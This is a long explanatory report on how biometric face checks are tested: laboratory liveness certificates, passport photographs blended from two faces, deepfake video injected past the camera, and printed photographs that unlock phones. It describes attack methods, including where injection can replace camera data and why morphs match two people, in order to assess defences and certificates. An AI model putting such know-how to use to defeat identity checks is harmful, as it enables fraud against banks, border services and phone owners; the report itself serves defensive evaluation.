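A bank could reasonably prefer the Identy.io system, even though it exceeded the BPCER limit, if a missed attack cost the bank far more than a review. The comparison with Paravision's system is less certain because the passive test left out the live capture. Nobody knows how many attacks to expect in 100,000 checks, but if attacks are rare, genuine users will trigger most of the alarms in any system with a BPCER of several per cent.

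Allowing another try reduces the burden on genuine users but also helps attackers. If the outcomes of two attempts with IDEMIA's system were independent, only 0.23% of genuine users would fail both, or about 230 people instead of 4,800. An attacker's chance of passing PAD at least once would rise from 3.3% to 6.5%. With five attempts it would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)⁵ ≈ 15%

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. A customer who fails in a dark room will probably fail there again, and a system that detects a mask once may detect it every time. An attacker who changes the lighting or switches to a different object could do better than the formula suggests. The attacker would also have to pass the face matcher, which the APCER does not measure, so an operator needs to know the IAPAR too. The operator also has reason to limit the number of attempts.

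### What a laboratory pass covers

Many suppliers advertise a pass from a test laboratory, often with the words "ISO 30107-3 compliant", but the standard has no pass mark. It describes how to measure and report errors, and the levels that suppliers quote belong to a programme run by the laboratory iBeta (VU Security, *ISO/IEC 30107-3*). The standard does not cover the security of the system as a whole or attacks anywhere other than at the capture device (ISO, 2023).

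iBeta's Level 1 uses cheap objects that are easy to make, and Level 2 uses more sophisticated and expensive ones. In June 2025, iBeta added a Level 3 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, starting with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. The supplier pays for the test, and iBeta publishes the names of those that pass.

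Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* says that iBeta requires an APCER of 0% but often allows a BPCER of up to 15%, and that many suppliers do not publish their BPCER. Paravision has a commercial interest in promoting the DHS test, in which it did well, but its point about the BPCER is important because, in the bank example, a rate of 15% would mean about 15,000 false alarms.

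In NIST's tests, with the BPCER fixed at 1%, every algorithm missed at least 7% of Type 1 impersonation attacks. If the BPCER could rise to 15%, four of the 82 algorithms could reduce their misses to 1% for Type 1 attacks, but none could do so for Type 4.

Some suppliers have passed laboratory tests without using this allowance. Innovatrics' *Level 1 iBeta Presentation Attack Detection Conformance* reports that its product passed Levels 1 and 2, detecting all 1,500 attacks and accepting every genuine user. In NIST's test, the company's two prototypes missed 76% and 85% of Type 1 attacks when 1% of genuine users were wrongly rejected (a BPCER of 1%). The software versions, images and attacks may all have differed, so the results need not contradict each other. Even a perfect score is evidence only about the kinds of attack that the laboratory used.

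In NIST's test, ID R&D's algorithm missed no prints but missed 42% of attacks of two undisclosed types. The company had also passed Levels 1 and 2 of iBeta's test. ID R&D's *iBeta Tested Liveness Detection* reports a perfect PAD score on a Samsung Galaxy S8 Plus and an iPhone 6S Plus. The version that passed may not be the one NIST tested, and two phones cannot represent the range of devices customers use.

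A laboratory pass shows that one version of a product stopped a defined set of attacks in an independent test. That is still useful to know, since one system in DHS's demonstration missed 88% of even the simplest attacks. But a pass does not rank products, and it may not show how many genuine users the product rejects.

Comparative tests can fill these gaps, but few organisations can run them. SAIC (2026), the company whose laboratory carried out the DHS tests, gives several reasons, including cost, the need for specialised expertise and a shortage of secret test images that reflect real conditions. SAIC sells such expertise, but the small number of public comparisons supports its account. Since NIST's 2023 report, SAIC's laboratory has produced most of the comparative evidence described here.

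A buyer that has only a certificate can ask the supplier for the missing details: the APCER for each type of attack, the BPCER at the same threshold, the phones and lighting used in the test, and whether the certified version is the one on sale.

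## Tests of passport photographs blended from two faces

In many countries, passport applicants supply their own photograph. If two people blend photographs of their faces into one image, called a morph, and one of them applies with it, the passport office may issue a genuine passport that both can use. Liveness detection at the border does not help, because each traveller shows the camera their own live face and the altered image is in the passport.

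### Why one photograph can match two people

The embedding of a good morph lies between the embeddings of the two people. Suppose two accomplices have the embeddings A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.8, −0.6), and their morph has the embedding M = (1, 0). The distance between A and B is 1.2, but M is only 0.63 from each of them. For embeddings of length 1, like these, distance d and cosine similarity s are related by

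d² = 2 − 2s

The similarity is therefore 0.28 between the accomplices and 0.80 between the morph and each of them. At a threshold of 0.5, the software tells the accomplices apart but matches each of them to the morph.

A lower match threshold makes it easier for a blended photograph to match both people. A threshold above 0.80 would stop this morph, but it would also reject many genuine travellers, whose passport photographs may be almost ten years old.

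A more accurate model does not solve the problem either. It might reduce the similarity between A and B from 0.28 to 0, but a morph halfway between them would still have a similarity of 0.71 to each. A threshold set using pairs of strangers, who score near 0, can be far below 0.71, so the morph can match both people. Real morphs don't always fall halfway between the two embeddings, because the software blends pictures rather than embeddings, and some fail to match one of the two people.

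NIST's results are consistent with this reasoning. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that in 2022 the more accurate algorithms tended to be particularly vulnerable to morphs. According to the same site's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan showed in 2026 that five leading developers had greatly reduced their algorithms' miss rates over seven years but had barely reduced the algorithms' vulnerability to morphs. Ngan hopes that morphing will become less of a problem if algorithms can be made to tell twins apart, which would require a different kind of improvement from telling strangers apart.

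Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna is slightly more optimistic. She uses a measure from ISO/IEC 20059:2025 that counts how many pictures of the two people match their blended photograph, and on how many recognition systems. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports her early finding that recognition systems are improving, though the attacks are too.

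### From the first demonstration to border cases

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni first described the attack in *The Magic Passport* (2014). According to *Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026), they aligned the features of two faces, blended them into one image and showed that both people could use it to pass automated and human checks. They did not test whether a passport office would accept such a photograph. In 2018, *Der Spiegel* reported that activists had got a photomontage into a German passport.

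In one of the criminal cases that followed, passengers on a single flight in 2020 passed through automated gates with morphed passports, according to a Slovenian Interior Ministry official cited by Biometric Update. A Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros.

Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, describes suspected morphs in applications for Australian travel authorisations, which people submit from their own phones. His department could not confirm that the images were morphs because it did not have the original photographs.

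Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that nobody knows how common morphs are. Traditional border and immigration work revealed the known cases, so those cases show that the attack has worked but not how often.

### Detection with one photograph or two

Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph, so a passport office can use it even for a first-time applicant. The software checks for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the irises and nostrils or uneven skin texture.

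Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with one that officials know is genuine, usually a live picture from a border gate. It often uses face recognition, so it can look for differences in identity as well as traces of editing. In the example above, a live picture of A would have a similarity of about 0.80 to the morph, but should score higher against a good recent photograph of A alone. Some researchers also use the live picture to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the morph.

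NIST has tested both kinds of software since 2018 on images that developers cannot see. The table shows the share of morphs the software detects when it wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs.

| Test | Published | Morphs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, almost all detectors and morph types | 2020 | under 12% |
| Single image, best results on familiar morphing software | 2025 | up to 100% |
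| Single image, unfamiliar morphing software | 2025 | can be well below 40% |
| Differential, one leading algorithm | 2026 | about 72% |

The 2020 figure comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), which reports one exception. A detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection, but the university had also developed the method that produced those morphs. Single-image detectors still depend on prior exposure to the morphing method, and a criminal can choose software that is new to the detector.

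Differential detectors are more consistent. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best ones caught between 72% and 90% of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. The German supplier secunet says its algorithm detected 82% of NIST's manually made morphs at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% when allowed a rate of about 4%. Detection has improved greatly since September 2019, when the four algorithms shown in NIST (2022) slides missed every manually made morph at a 1% false alarm rate.

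NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated with new results in January 2026, compares algorithms at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%, so a buyer should check which rate a supplier quotes. These are all technology tests, so a border service would still have to try a detector at its own gates.

### Printed photographs

Some passport offices accept a paper photograph and scan it. Printing breaks the picture into dots of ink, and scanning adds noise and changes the colours. These changes can hide the traces of blending that single-image detectors look for.

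Paulo and colleagues printed and rescanned 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs, then tested eight single-image detectors trained only on digital files. For each detector, they reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The average rose from 11% on the digital files to about 42% on the scans. Doubling the scanning resolution made almost no difference, and a second scanner gave an average of about 39% to 40%.

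The best detector's equal error rate rose from 1.1% to between 7% and 8.5%. A detector that Paulo and colleagues had developed did worst. Its equal error rate rose from 5.1% to more than 75%, and for three of the six morphing methods it scored every scanned morph as more likely to be genuine than any real photograph.

Printing hid the morphs from most of the detectors without making them much less useful to an attacker. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the four face recognition models that the researchers tested still accepted between 81% and 99.5% of the scanned morphs, depending on the model and morphing method.

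The study used one printer. None of its detectors was trained on scanned pictures, so better training might recover some of the lost accuracy. With only 204 genuine photographs, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about two false alarms, so the results cannot replace NIST's figures at that rate.

The type of error a detector will make is also hard to predict. In NIST's 2020 test, most algorithms flagged nearly all scanned photographs as morphs, including the genuine ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues' detector mostly missed morphs. An office that scans photographs would need to test a detector on its own scans before relying on it.

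### How well people detect morphs

People are good at recognising familiar faces in very different photographs but poor at matching a stranger to a picture. Ngan and Grother illustrate this with a morph of two well-known people, which is easy to recognise, and a morph of two strangers, which looks like an ordinary photograph of somebody else. Morphs are especially hard to detect when the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

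David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde presented a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as matches for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them reduced this rate by only 10 per cent, so they still accepted more than half. According to Biometric Update, he also said that in other studies, people whose jobs involve checking identity had done no better than the public. Robertson recommends choosing border staff who are naturally exceptional at matching unfamiliar faces.

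The Polish guard's success shows that an alert officer can catch a morph, but the experiments suggest that a border service can't rely on officers to do so. They also suggest that an office gains only a limited amount from having staff review the photographs that software has flagged, because a photograph may be a morph even if the reviewer sees nothing wrong with it.

### NIST's advice for passport offices and borders

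In their 2025 guidance for organisations that plan to use morph detection, Ngan and Grother advise each organisation to choose a threshold based on its risk of fraud and the number of cases its staff can investigate. For example, if an office receives 10,000 genuine photographs a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means about 100 needless investigations. If staff can handle only 30, the office has to reduce the rate to 0.3%, and it will then miss more morphs.

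For applications, they suggest combining several checks:

- Software searches for the new photograph among all earlier applicants. A morph may return two different people, or one person with a high but unusually reduced score.
- A face matcher and a differential detector compare the photograph with the applicant's earlier passport pictures.
- A single-image detector examines the new photograph.
- Staff look for visible traces of blending and, if the photograph is a digital file, check its stored data for signs of editing.

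If the evidence suggests a morph, the office can reject the application, keep the documents as evidence and require a new photograph taken under trusted conditions. Comparing the submitted photograph with earlier pictures may fail to expose a morph, because an earlier picture may itself be one. The comparison is impossible for first-time applicants, because the office has no earlier pictures of them.

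At an automated border gate, morph detection adds false alarms to the errors of the face matcher. Ngan and Grother say that the operator could compensate by making the matcher less strict, at the risk of accepting more impostors. Morphs would also be more likely to match, so the gate would rely more on the morph detector. The operator could instead skip morph detection for passports from countries that take photographs under supervision, which would reduce false alarms without loosening the matcher.

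When the software flags a traveller, the recommended response is a second inspection with a new, high-quality live photograph. Officers repeat the comparisons and look for differences in lasting features such as scars, moles and ears. Low similarity between the live photograph and a recently issued passport photograph is suspicious, but ageing, injury or surgery can also cause it. If the passport contains fingerprints, officers can compare those too. Passport offices often collect fingerprints in person, so an accomplice who did not apply for the passport should fail this check.

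According to Biometric Update, Ngan suggested in 2026 running the best detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. A border service could then learn how many morphs it encounters without delaying travellers, but it would miss the chance to stop the people it flagged.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the application process one of the most effective defences. An official can watch as the picture is taken, or a vetted photographer can take it and send it directly to the passport office. Either way, the applicant has no chance to replace the file.

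They place less trust in unattended booths and phone apps. A booth needs presentation attack detection, since an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a blended photograph, and it must prevent anyone from uploading a different picture. An app on the applicant's own phone also needs protection against injected images.

On 1 May 2025, German passport and identity card offices generally stopped accepting paper photographs. Applicants can have their picture taken at the office for 6 euros, or go to a registered photographer who sends it through a secured online service. The change removes both the applicant's control over the file and the scanning step that makes detectors less accurate.

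The change also requires offices to have cameras and secure connections, and photographers to register and use the approved service. In countries where offices are far apart, applicants may have to travel a long way for supervised capture. Ngan and Grother suggest reducing this travel by authorising photographers at places such as town halls and post offices.

Germany's rule leaves several gaps. A dishonest photographer, or someone who breaks into the photographer's computer, could still alter a picture before it is sent, because secure transmission protects the file only after that point. Most adult German passports last ten years, so some with photographs from the old procedure will remain valid until 2035. German border gates will also still receive passports from countries where applicants supply their own photographs. For those travellers, the live picture at the gate may be the first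 trustworthy one officials have.

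## Tests against video fed in past the camera

A deepfake is a picture or video in which software has generated a face or swapped one person's face for another's. An attacker can use one against a remote identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows it on a screen in front of the phone. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with the deepfake, so the software receives it as if the camera had just recorded it. Standardised tests of injection attack detection (IAD) are newer than tests with prints and masks, and they measure whether a skilled tester can get in at all rather than how often attacks succeed.

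### Why a liveness test does not cover injection

The paper textures and tablet edges that help PAD detect an attack may be absent from an injected video. Carta, a laboratory director who edited the European specification for injection tests, explains that good PAD easily detects a screen, but a false video stream loses little or no picture quality and contains no screen to detect. Some PAD methods may also react to flaws in injected video, but PAD tests under ISO/IEC 30107 exclude injection, so an APCER of 0% for prints and masks is no evidence that a method reacts to those flaws.

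An injected video can be a real recording as well as a deepfake. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, whose text appears in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, divides attack content into three groups: unmodified recordings of the victim, modified recordings such as face swaps, and wholly artificial faces. Software that looks for signs of editing will find none in an unmodified recording.

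Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics described three points where an attacker can replace the data, as reported in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026):

- At the camera feed, the app receives pictures from a false camera, or altered pictures from the real one.
- Inside the app or device, the attacker swaps the picture after the camera has delivered it.
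- On the link to the server, the picture changes between the app and the computer that makes the decision.

An attacker needs at least partial control of the device, so most injection attacks happen on unsupervised devices. They are harder on a phone than on a computer but possible on both. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics, quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, consider injection attacks far easier to scale up than presentation attacks. Once attackers have found a way to inject video, they can repeat the attack in large numbers without having to hold a mask up to a camera each time.

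Suppliers disagree about which of the three points they have to protect. According to Allgrove, some think they are not responsible for the data once their app has processed it. A bank that buys the app from one company and the server software from another could therefore leave the link between the two products unprotected without noticing.

### Four defences and their weaknesses

Device integrity checks look for signs that someone has modified the phone, that a computer is imitating a phone, or that the camera is really a program. The attacker controls the equipment these checks run on, so he can try to hide the signs or interfere with the checks. CEN/TS 18099 concludes that an app cannot be sure its data came from a trusted camera. A service that runs in a web browser can be even less sure, because it has less control over the camera than a phone app does.

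In signed capture, the device attaches a digital signature to each picture, and the server rejects any picture that doesn't match its signature. This protects the picture well on its way to the server, but the signature shows only that nobody changed the data after the device signed it. If the app does the signing, a false camera can feed it a deepfake, and the app will sign that too.

Cameras that sign their own pictures would close this gap. The European experts consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, since many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection. A signing camera would also sign a picture of a screen, so the service would still need presentation attack detection (PAD).

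Random challenges adapt active PAD methods to make it harder to use a video prepared in advance. The service varies the order of head movements, the camera's focus or the light from the screen, and checks whether the picture changes to match. If there are only two possible orders of movement, a prepared video has a 50% chance of matching, and an attacker who tries five times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 equally likely orders, the chance is 1% for one attempt and about 5% for five. The specification gives more than a hundred orders as an example of enough variety to prevent prepared attacks. It also requires the server to choose the order, because an attacker could change a choice made on his own device.

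The calculation assumes that the attacker has prepared only one video. He could prepare many and select the right one, or use a deepfake that follows his own movements live. Live deepfakes usually have more visible flaws, so the image analysis is more likely to detect them. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described one method that shows random shapes on the phone's screen and looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A deepfake would have to reproduce each reflection in the right order, without the attacker knowing which shape comes next. Schuckers said this makes attacks harder, but the conference report gives no error rates for it. Challenges can also slow genuine users down and lead to failed attempts, a problem that DHS found with active PAD.

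Image analysis checks for traces of manipulation, such as blur around the mouth or an unexpected resolution. Its results depend on the examples used to train it. Schuckers found that in most of the standard training collections of face swaps, the swapped faces did not match the person they were meant to imitate. A face matcher should reject those fakes anyway, so detecting them adds little protection. Face-swapping apps also vary widely in quality. In her laboratory's examples, every frame from one app matched the target, while no frame from another did, although its result looked convincing at a glance.

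The specification recommends combining defences against the method of injection with defences against the content. An attacker then has to get the video into the system unnoticed and also make it good enough to pass. A live, high-quality deepfake is still difficult to detect if it reaches the app through a false camera that the integrity check does not recognise.

### How a European evaluation works

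CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. The specification treats an attack as a combination of an injection method and a type of content. Face swaps made with the same software count as one type of content, so testing them with two injection methods gives two kinds of attack. A product may stop one but not the other.

An evaluation starts with a document called the security target, which describes the product, the threats considered and the defences against them. The supplier may write it, but the laboratory has to check that it covers all existing threats to the product. The laboratory then chooses a representative set of content and tries to get it past the defences. It can test the injection attack detection (IAD) component alone or the full system, including face matching.

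One success is enough to identify a vulnerability. If the laboratory repeats the success at least once, it has also shown that an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. It then rates the attack by the effort involved, including:

- the time and expertise needed
- knowledge of the product and access to it
- equipment
- access to the victim's face data
- how closely anyone supervises the check

The evaluation has three levels, basic, substantial and high, which differ in the number of attacks and days of testing they require. David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta explained the scoring in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that iBeta sponsored. He believed that the substantial level covers attacks rated up to 39 points and the high level those up to 49. On those figures, an attack rated 42 would count against a product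 at the high level but not at the substantial level. A product could therefore pass at the substantial level even if a known attack that takes more effort worked against it every time.

The pass decision depends on whether the laboratory found and repeated an attack, and on that attack's rating. The laboratory also tests the product with genuine users, because a product that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The specification gives wrongly rejecting more than 15% of genuine users (the BPCER) as an example of a rate too high for a positive result. Paravision says iBeta often makes the same generous 15% allowance in its PAD tests.

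| | PAD test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Injection test under CEN/TS 18099 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | An object or altered appearance in front of the camera | Data that replaces the camera's output |
| Main result | Share of attacks that PAD passes | Whether an attack works and can be repeated, and how much effort it takes |
| Pass mark | None in the standard | A decision rule in the specification |
| Genuine users | BPCER | BPCER, or FNMR for a full system |

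The difference comes from the two professions involved. Andrew Hughes, a standards specialist at the supplier FaceTec, says in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* that biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while computer security testers check whether they got in.

The security approach makes sense when an attacker can copy a successful method, but it can miss attacks that work only occasionally. If an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, a laboratory that tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who automates 1,000 attempts could expect about ten successes. A pass under CEN/TS 18099 therefore does not give a bank an attack success rate for estimating its losses.

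The laboratory does not test defences against presentation attacks, so the specification recommends a separate PAD test for a full system. The laboratory also does not evaluate how well a supplier has built cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. Defences against injection usually depend on cryptography, so a buyer needs separate evidence that these mechanisms are well built.

### What results are public

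Carta and colleagues have published several studies of injection since 2021, including a 2023 paper on how injected video can challenge even state-of-the-art PAD. This research supports separate tests, although Carta has a commercial interest in them because his laboratory sells them. Allgrove has reported large differences between injection methods, for instance that programs imitating a whole phone mostly fail against IAD. This is useful experience from a test laboratory, but a buyer cannot calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many products and attempts it covers.

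Tests by outsiders can show that a particular service is vulnerable. In 2026, for example, a detection supplier enrolled synthetic faces in Google's selfie video check. The supplier made only two attempts, so the test cannot show how often the check fails.

For some products, the public evidence is the supplier's own announcement. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, announced that an accredited laboratory had tested its product against the CEN specification. It cited this test and several other certificates to claim that it was the only supplier that met the biometric requirements in NIST's latest digital identity guidelines. Such an announcement is not a test report, although the laboratory may well have done thorough work.

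A statement that a product "passed CEN/TS 18099" omits the same details as a bare PAD certificate, including the BPCER and the version and devices tested. It also omits the level, the injection methods and content tried, and whether the laboratory tested the IAD component or a full system. Yambay said iBeta is content if any part of a system stops the attack. That is reasonable for a bank buying the whole system, but a bank that buys only the IAD component and combines it with other software may not get the same protection.

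A buyer can ask the supplier for the laboratory's report, which should state how many methods and types of content the laboratory used. The same questions apply to other certificates. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules for a widely used industry certificate, contain a clause on injection attacks for face verification, but the iProov announcement cites its FIDO certificate for presentation attack detection. In February 2026, Allgrove described both injection attack detection products and standardised tests as still maturing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*.

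### The US government's new deepfake tests

On 21 September 2026, DHS announced RIVR-2, the second round of its Remote Identity Validation Rally (Kimery, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 2026). Its targets include AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. The deepfake tests are part of a new experimental series called RIVR-X.

The fake documents in the earlier round were physical cards, some costing only 50 to 100 dollars, according to Biometric Update's *Inside DHS's RIVR*. The median system detected 87% of them. That figure doesn't measure how well the same systems would handle a document that exists only as a computer-generated image. In the new round, suppliers of document checks can choose to have their products tested on digitally generated or altered documents too, but those that expect poor results can decline.

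When DHS scores document checks, it counts a failure to process a fake document as a successful detection and a failure to process a genuine one as a false rejection. This scoring matches a service that refuses every customer whose document it cannot read, but a high detection rate may partly reflect processing failures rather than an ability to recognise forgeries.

Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* reports that each supplier in the deepfake track will contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but other products may miss. DHS will use the images to see which ways of making deepfakes are hardest to detect and whether detectors can handle fakes made by unfamiliar methods. Pooling the images gives each detector a wider test than its own developer could provide.

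Participants contribute images that their own products already detect, so these images will not include a deepfake that defeats every participant. DHS is also asking other organisations for attack images, which could fill this gap if they are harder to detect. Each participant's own images should count separately in its result, since it chose them because its product detects them.

The track examines what an image shows, not how it reaches the software. A product could detect every deepfake in the collection and still accept an unmodified recording of the victim through a false camera. The results will therefore cover only image analysis, one of the four defences, and a buyer will still need an injection test. ISO/IEC is also treating the two subjects separately. Its proposed standard, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, covers deepfake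 detection alone.

DHS has treated the injection of video past the camera mainly as a research problem. Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security seeks tools to verify AI-generated digital twins* reports that in 2024 the department sought technology to protect live video from injection, for uses such as immigration interviews. In a newer call, DHS asks for protection that could work in several layers of a computer, including the operating system, browser and hardware.

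The deepfake track has produced no results yet. DHS expected to open applications in December 2026 and to continue testing into 2027. It will publish RIVR-2 results under aliases unless suppliers agree to be named, but it plans to name suppliers by default from the third round. Default naming would make it harder for suppliers to publicise only their good results.

### Whether a list of methods can keep up

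ISO and its partner body IEC are developing an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, from the European specification. Specialists in biometrics and information security are writing it together. The first draft, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), keeps the European division into methods and content. The draft's editor proposed adding more demanding security tests.

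In early 2025 Hughes expected a stable draft by January 2026, but ISO's public entry for the project, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, still lists a working draft. In June 2026, iBeta gave 2027 as the planned year of publication and said that many details were still under discussion. Until the standard is published, a supplier cannot truthfully claim to have passed it.

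One idea under discussion is a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try. Carta points out that without a shared method, each laboratory can design its own test, and passes from two laboratories may mean very different things. But suppliers can prepare for the methods on a published list, and attackers can look for others. NIST dealt with the same problem in presentation attack detection (PAD) by keeping some attack types secret.

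The standard-writers rate the effort an attack takes as well as listing methods. Yambay, who works on the ISO standard, said that this makes the test "a little bit future proof", because an attack's rating can fall as technology improves. In the earlier example, an attack rated 42 points was outside the substantial level. If new software made it easier and reduced its rating to 37, a laboratory would have to include it at that level without any change to the standard.

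This works for attacks that laboratories know about, but it does not help them find new ones. CEN/TS 18099 partly addresses this by requiring the laboratory to consider all existing threats, which gives it a reason to look beyond any list. How well the laboratory does this depends on the skill of its staff and how much time the supplier pays for. Carta warns that no system is invulnerable.

A product that passed in 2025 keeps its result unless somebody tests it again, even if an attack then rated at 42 points is now rated at 37. CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years, with a review after two, and DHS plans to run its tests about twice a year. An operator has good reason to set a similar time limit on a supplier's certificate and to require a new test when an easier attack appears or the product changes.

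## Outside tests of products in use: phones, online accounts and cars

Outsiders can test a finished product by buying a phone, opening an account or renting a car and trying an attack on it. These tests include parts that experiments on models leave out, such as the real camera, the manufacturer's threshold and any liveness check. In recent British and Dutch tests, a printed photograph of the owner unlocked more than half of the phones. Published attacks on road signs mostly failed against commercial cars, although two worked every time on one car.

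### How a product test differs from a model test

Outside testers rarely know a product's parameters, so they have to try something simple, such as a photograph, or develop an attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the product. They then see only the product's final decision. If a phone stays locked, the photograph may have scored too low in the face matcher, or presentation attack detection (PAD) may have classified it as paper. The testers can't tell which happened, so they don't know whether a better print would have worked.

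Trials with real objects are slow, so many product tests include only a few. A test that small can show that an attack is possible, but it measures the success rate poorly. If an attack works in 30% of attempts, a tester who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time. An attack that works in 70% of attempts has the same chance of succeeding all three times.

The result also describes only the version of the product that was tested. A manufacturer can change the software in a phone or an online service overnight, so researchers may not be able to repeat the test years later, as they could with a model whose parameters they had saved.

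### Phones and printed photographs

Consumer organisations have tested the most products. *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* (Speight) reports that the British organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and that a flat printed photograph fooled the face unlock on 133 of them. *Steeds meer telefoons met falende gezichtsherkenning* (van der Staak, 2026) reports that, of the phones the Dutch organisation Consumentenbond had tested since June 2023, 133 were still on sale, and a photograph fooled 92 of those.

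Both organisations had found lower shares in earlier counts, reported in Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* and in van der Staak's (2023) announcement, *Gezichtsherkenning telefoons makkelijk te omzeilen*.

| Country | Phones counted | Fooled by a photograph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Tested from August 2022, earlier count | 19 of 48 (40%) | Which? |
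| UK | Tested from October 2022, count of 2026 | 133 of 208 (64%) | Speight |
| Netherlands | Tested from August 2022, count of June 2023 | 26 of 60 (43%) | van der Staak |
| Netherlands | Tested from June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026 | 92 of 133 (69%) | van der Staak |

The British and Dutch counts can't be added together, because the organisations tested some of the same models.

The rise does not prove that phones have become less secure. Each organisation chooses which models to test, so a year with more cheap phones could raise the share. In the British tests, 53% of phones failed in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, which is not a steady trend. The Dutch percentage is uncertain, although both published figures are above half. Consumentenbond's *Gezichtsherkenning vaak niet veilig* (2026) said on 16 June that 53% of the tested phones then on sale had failed. The announcement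 of 69% came 23 days later and did not reconcile the two figures.

TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) lists expensive phones, costing 1,250 and 1,300 euros, among those that failed the Dutch test.

#### What depth sensing adds

Most Android phones, especially cheaper ones, use the ordinary front camera for face unlock. This camera takes a flat picture, and a good photograph of the owner can produce nearly the same picture as the owner's face.

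Apple's Face ID also measures the shape of the face, by projecting thousands of invisible dots onto it and mapping how far away each part is. A real nose is closer to the phone than the eyes are, while in a printed photo both are at almost the same distance. Some of the more expensive Android phones, including certain Honor models, have similar systems.

Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 have no depth sensors for face unlock, but their software analyses the camera's flat image well enough to reject a photograph in the British test. According to Speight, this software meets Class 3, the strictest security class for Android phones, and is considered safe enough for banking and payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones also passed the test, although a photograph had unlocked the previous range, the S25. A buyer therefore needs the result for the particular model, because the brand and type of camera are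 not enough to predict it.

Passing this test is a modest achievement, because a printed photograph is among the simplest presentation attacks. Some masks may still get past a sensor that stops every photograph, because masks have depth. The published counts also don't include how often each phone rejects its owner.

#### What a thief could reach

A thief who unlocks a phone with a photograph of its owner may still be unable to get into the owner's bank account. Android does not let financial apps use Class 1, its weakest class of face unlock, and most British banking apps ask for a fingerprint or PIN instead. But the thief could read private messages and look through photographs, which may include pictures of documents. With access to the owner's email, he could also reset the passwords of other services.

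Several manufacturers defended the feature as a convenience. Honor told Which? that such systems have technical limits and that it does not intend them for sensitive transactions. Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern for better protection, and pointed out that its phones require one after a restart or after more than four hours without use. This requirement limits how long a thief has to unlock a stolen phone with the photograph, but does not help if he uses it straight away.

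The consumer organisations disagree about whether a warning makes weak face recognition acceptable. Which? can still recommend a phone that fails its test if the phone clearly warns the owner during set-up that a photograph or a similar-looking person could unlock it. It found such warnings on 26 vulnerable Xiaomi phones, but judged them inadequate or missing on 27 models from Motorola and OnePlus. OnePlus replied that users must read a statement about the risks before turning on face unlock. Consumentenbond's director, Sandra Molenaar, argues that a phone should have good face recognition or none at all.

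A clear warning is a poor substitute for a better default because it helps only owners who read it and choose a fingerprint instead. Owners who tap through the set-up screens remain vulnerable.

#### One feature, two opposite results

In November 2026, Apple released a test version of its phone software that added face unlock to the iPhone Duo, a folding phone without depth sensors. Engadget's *The iPhone Duo gets face unlock with the latest iOS 27 beta* reports that a photograph of the user's face did not unlock the phone. Days later, a Chinese technology news item, 快科技's *博主实测翻车* (2026), described a blogger's video in which a photograph did unlock it.

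Both results may be accurate, since the photographs, the lighting and the number of attempts could all have differed. Neither test gives a success rate. If the video is genuine, it shows that a photograph can work, and a single failure in the other test does not refute that. However, the news item is a second-hand account that a user uploaded to a website.

T3's *Apple adding face unlock to iPhone Duo at last* quotes Apple's warning, in a later test version, that somebody who looks like the owner may be able to unlock the phone. Face unlock opens only the lock screen, and payments and saved passwords still require a fingerprint. It also stops working temporarily if the owner hasn't used the phone for more than 45 minutes.

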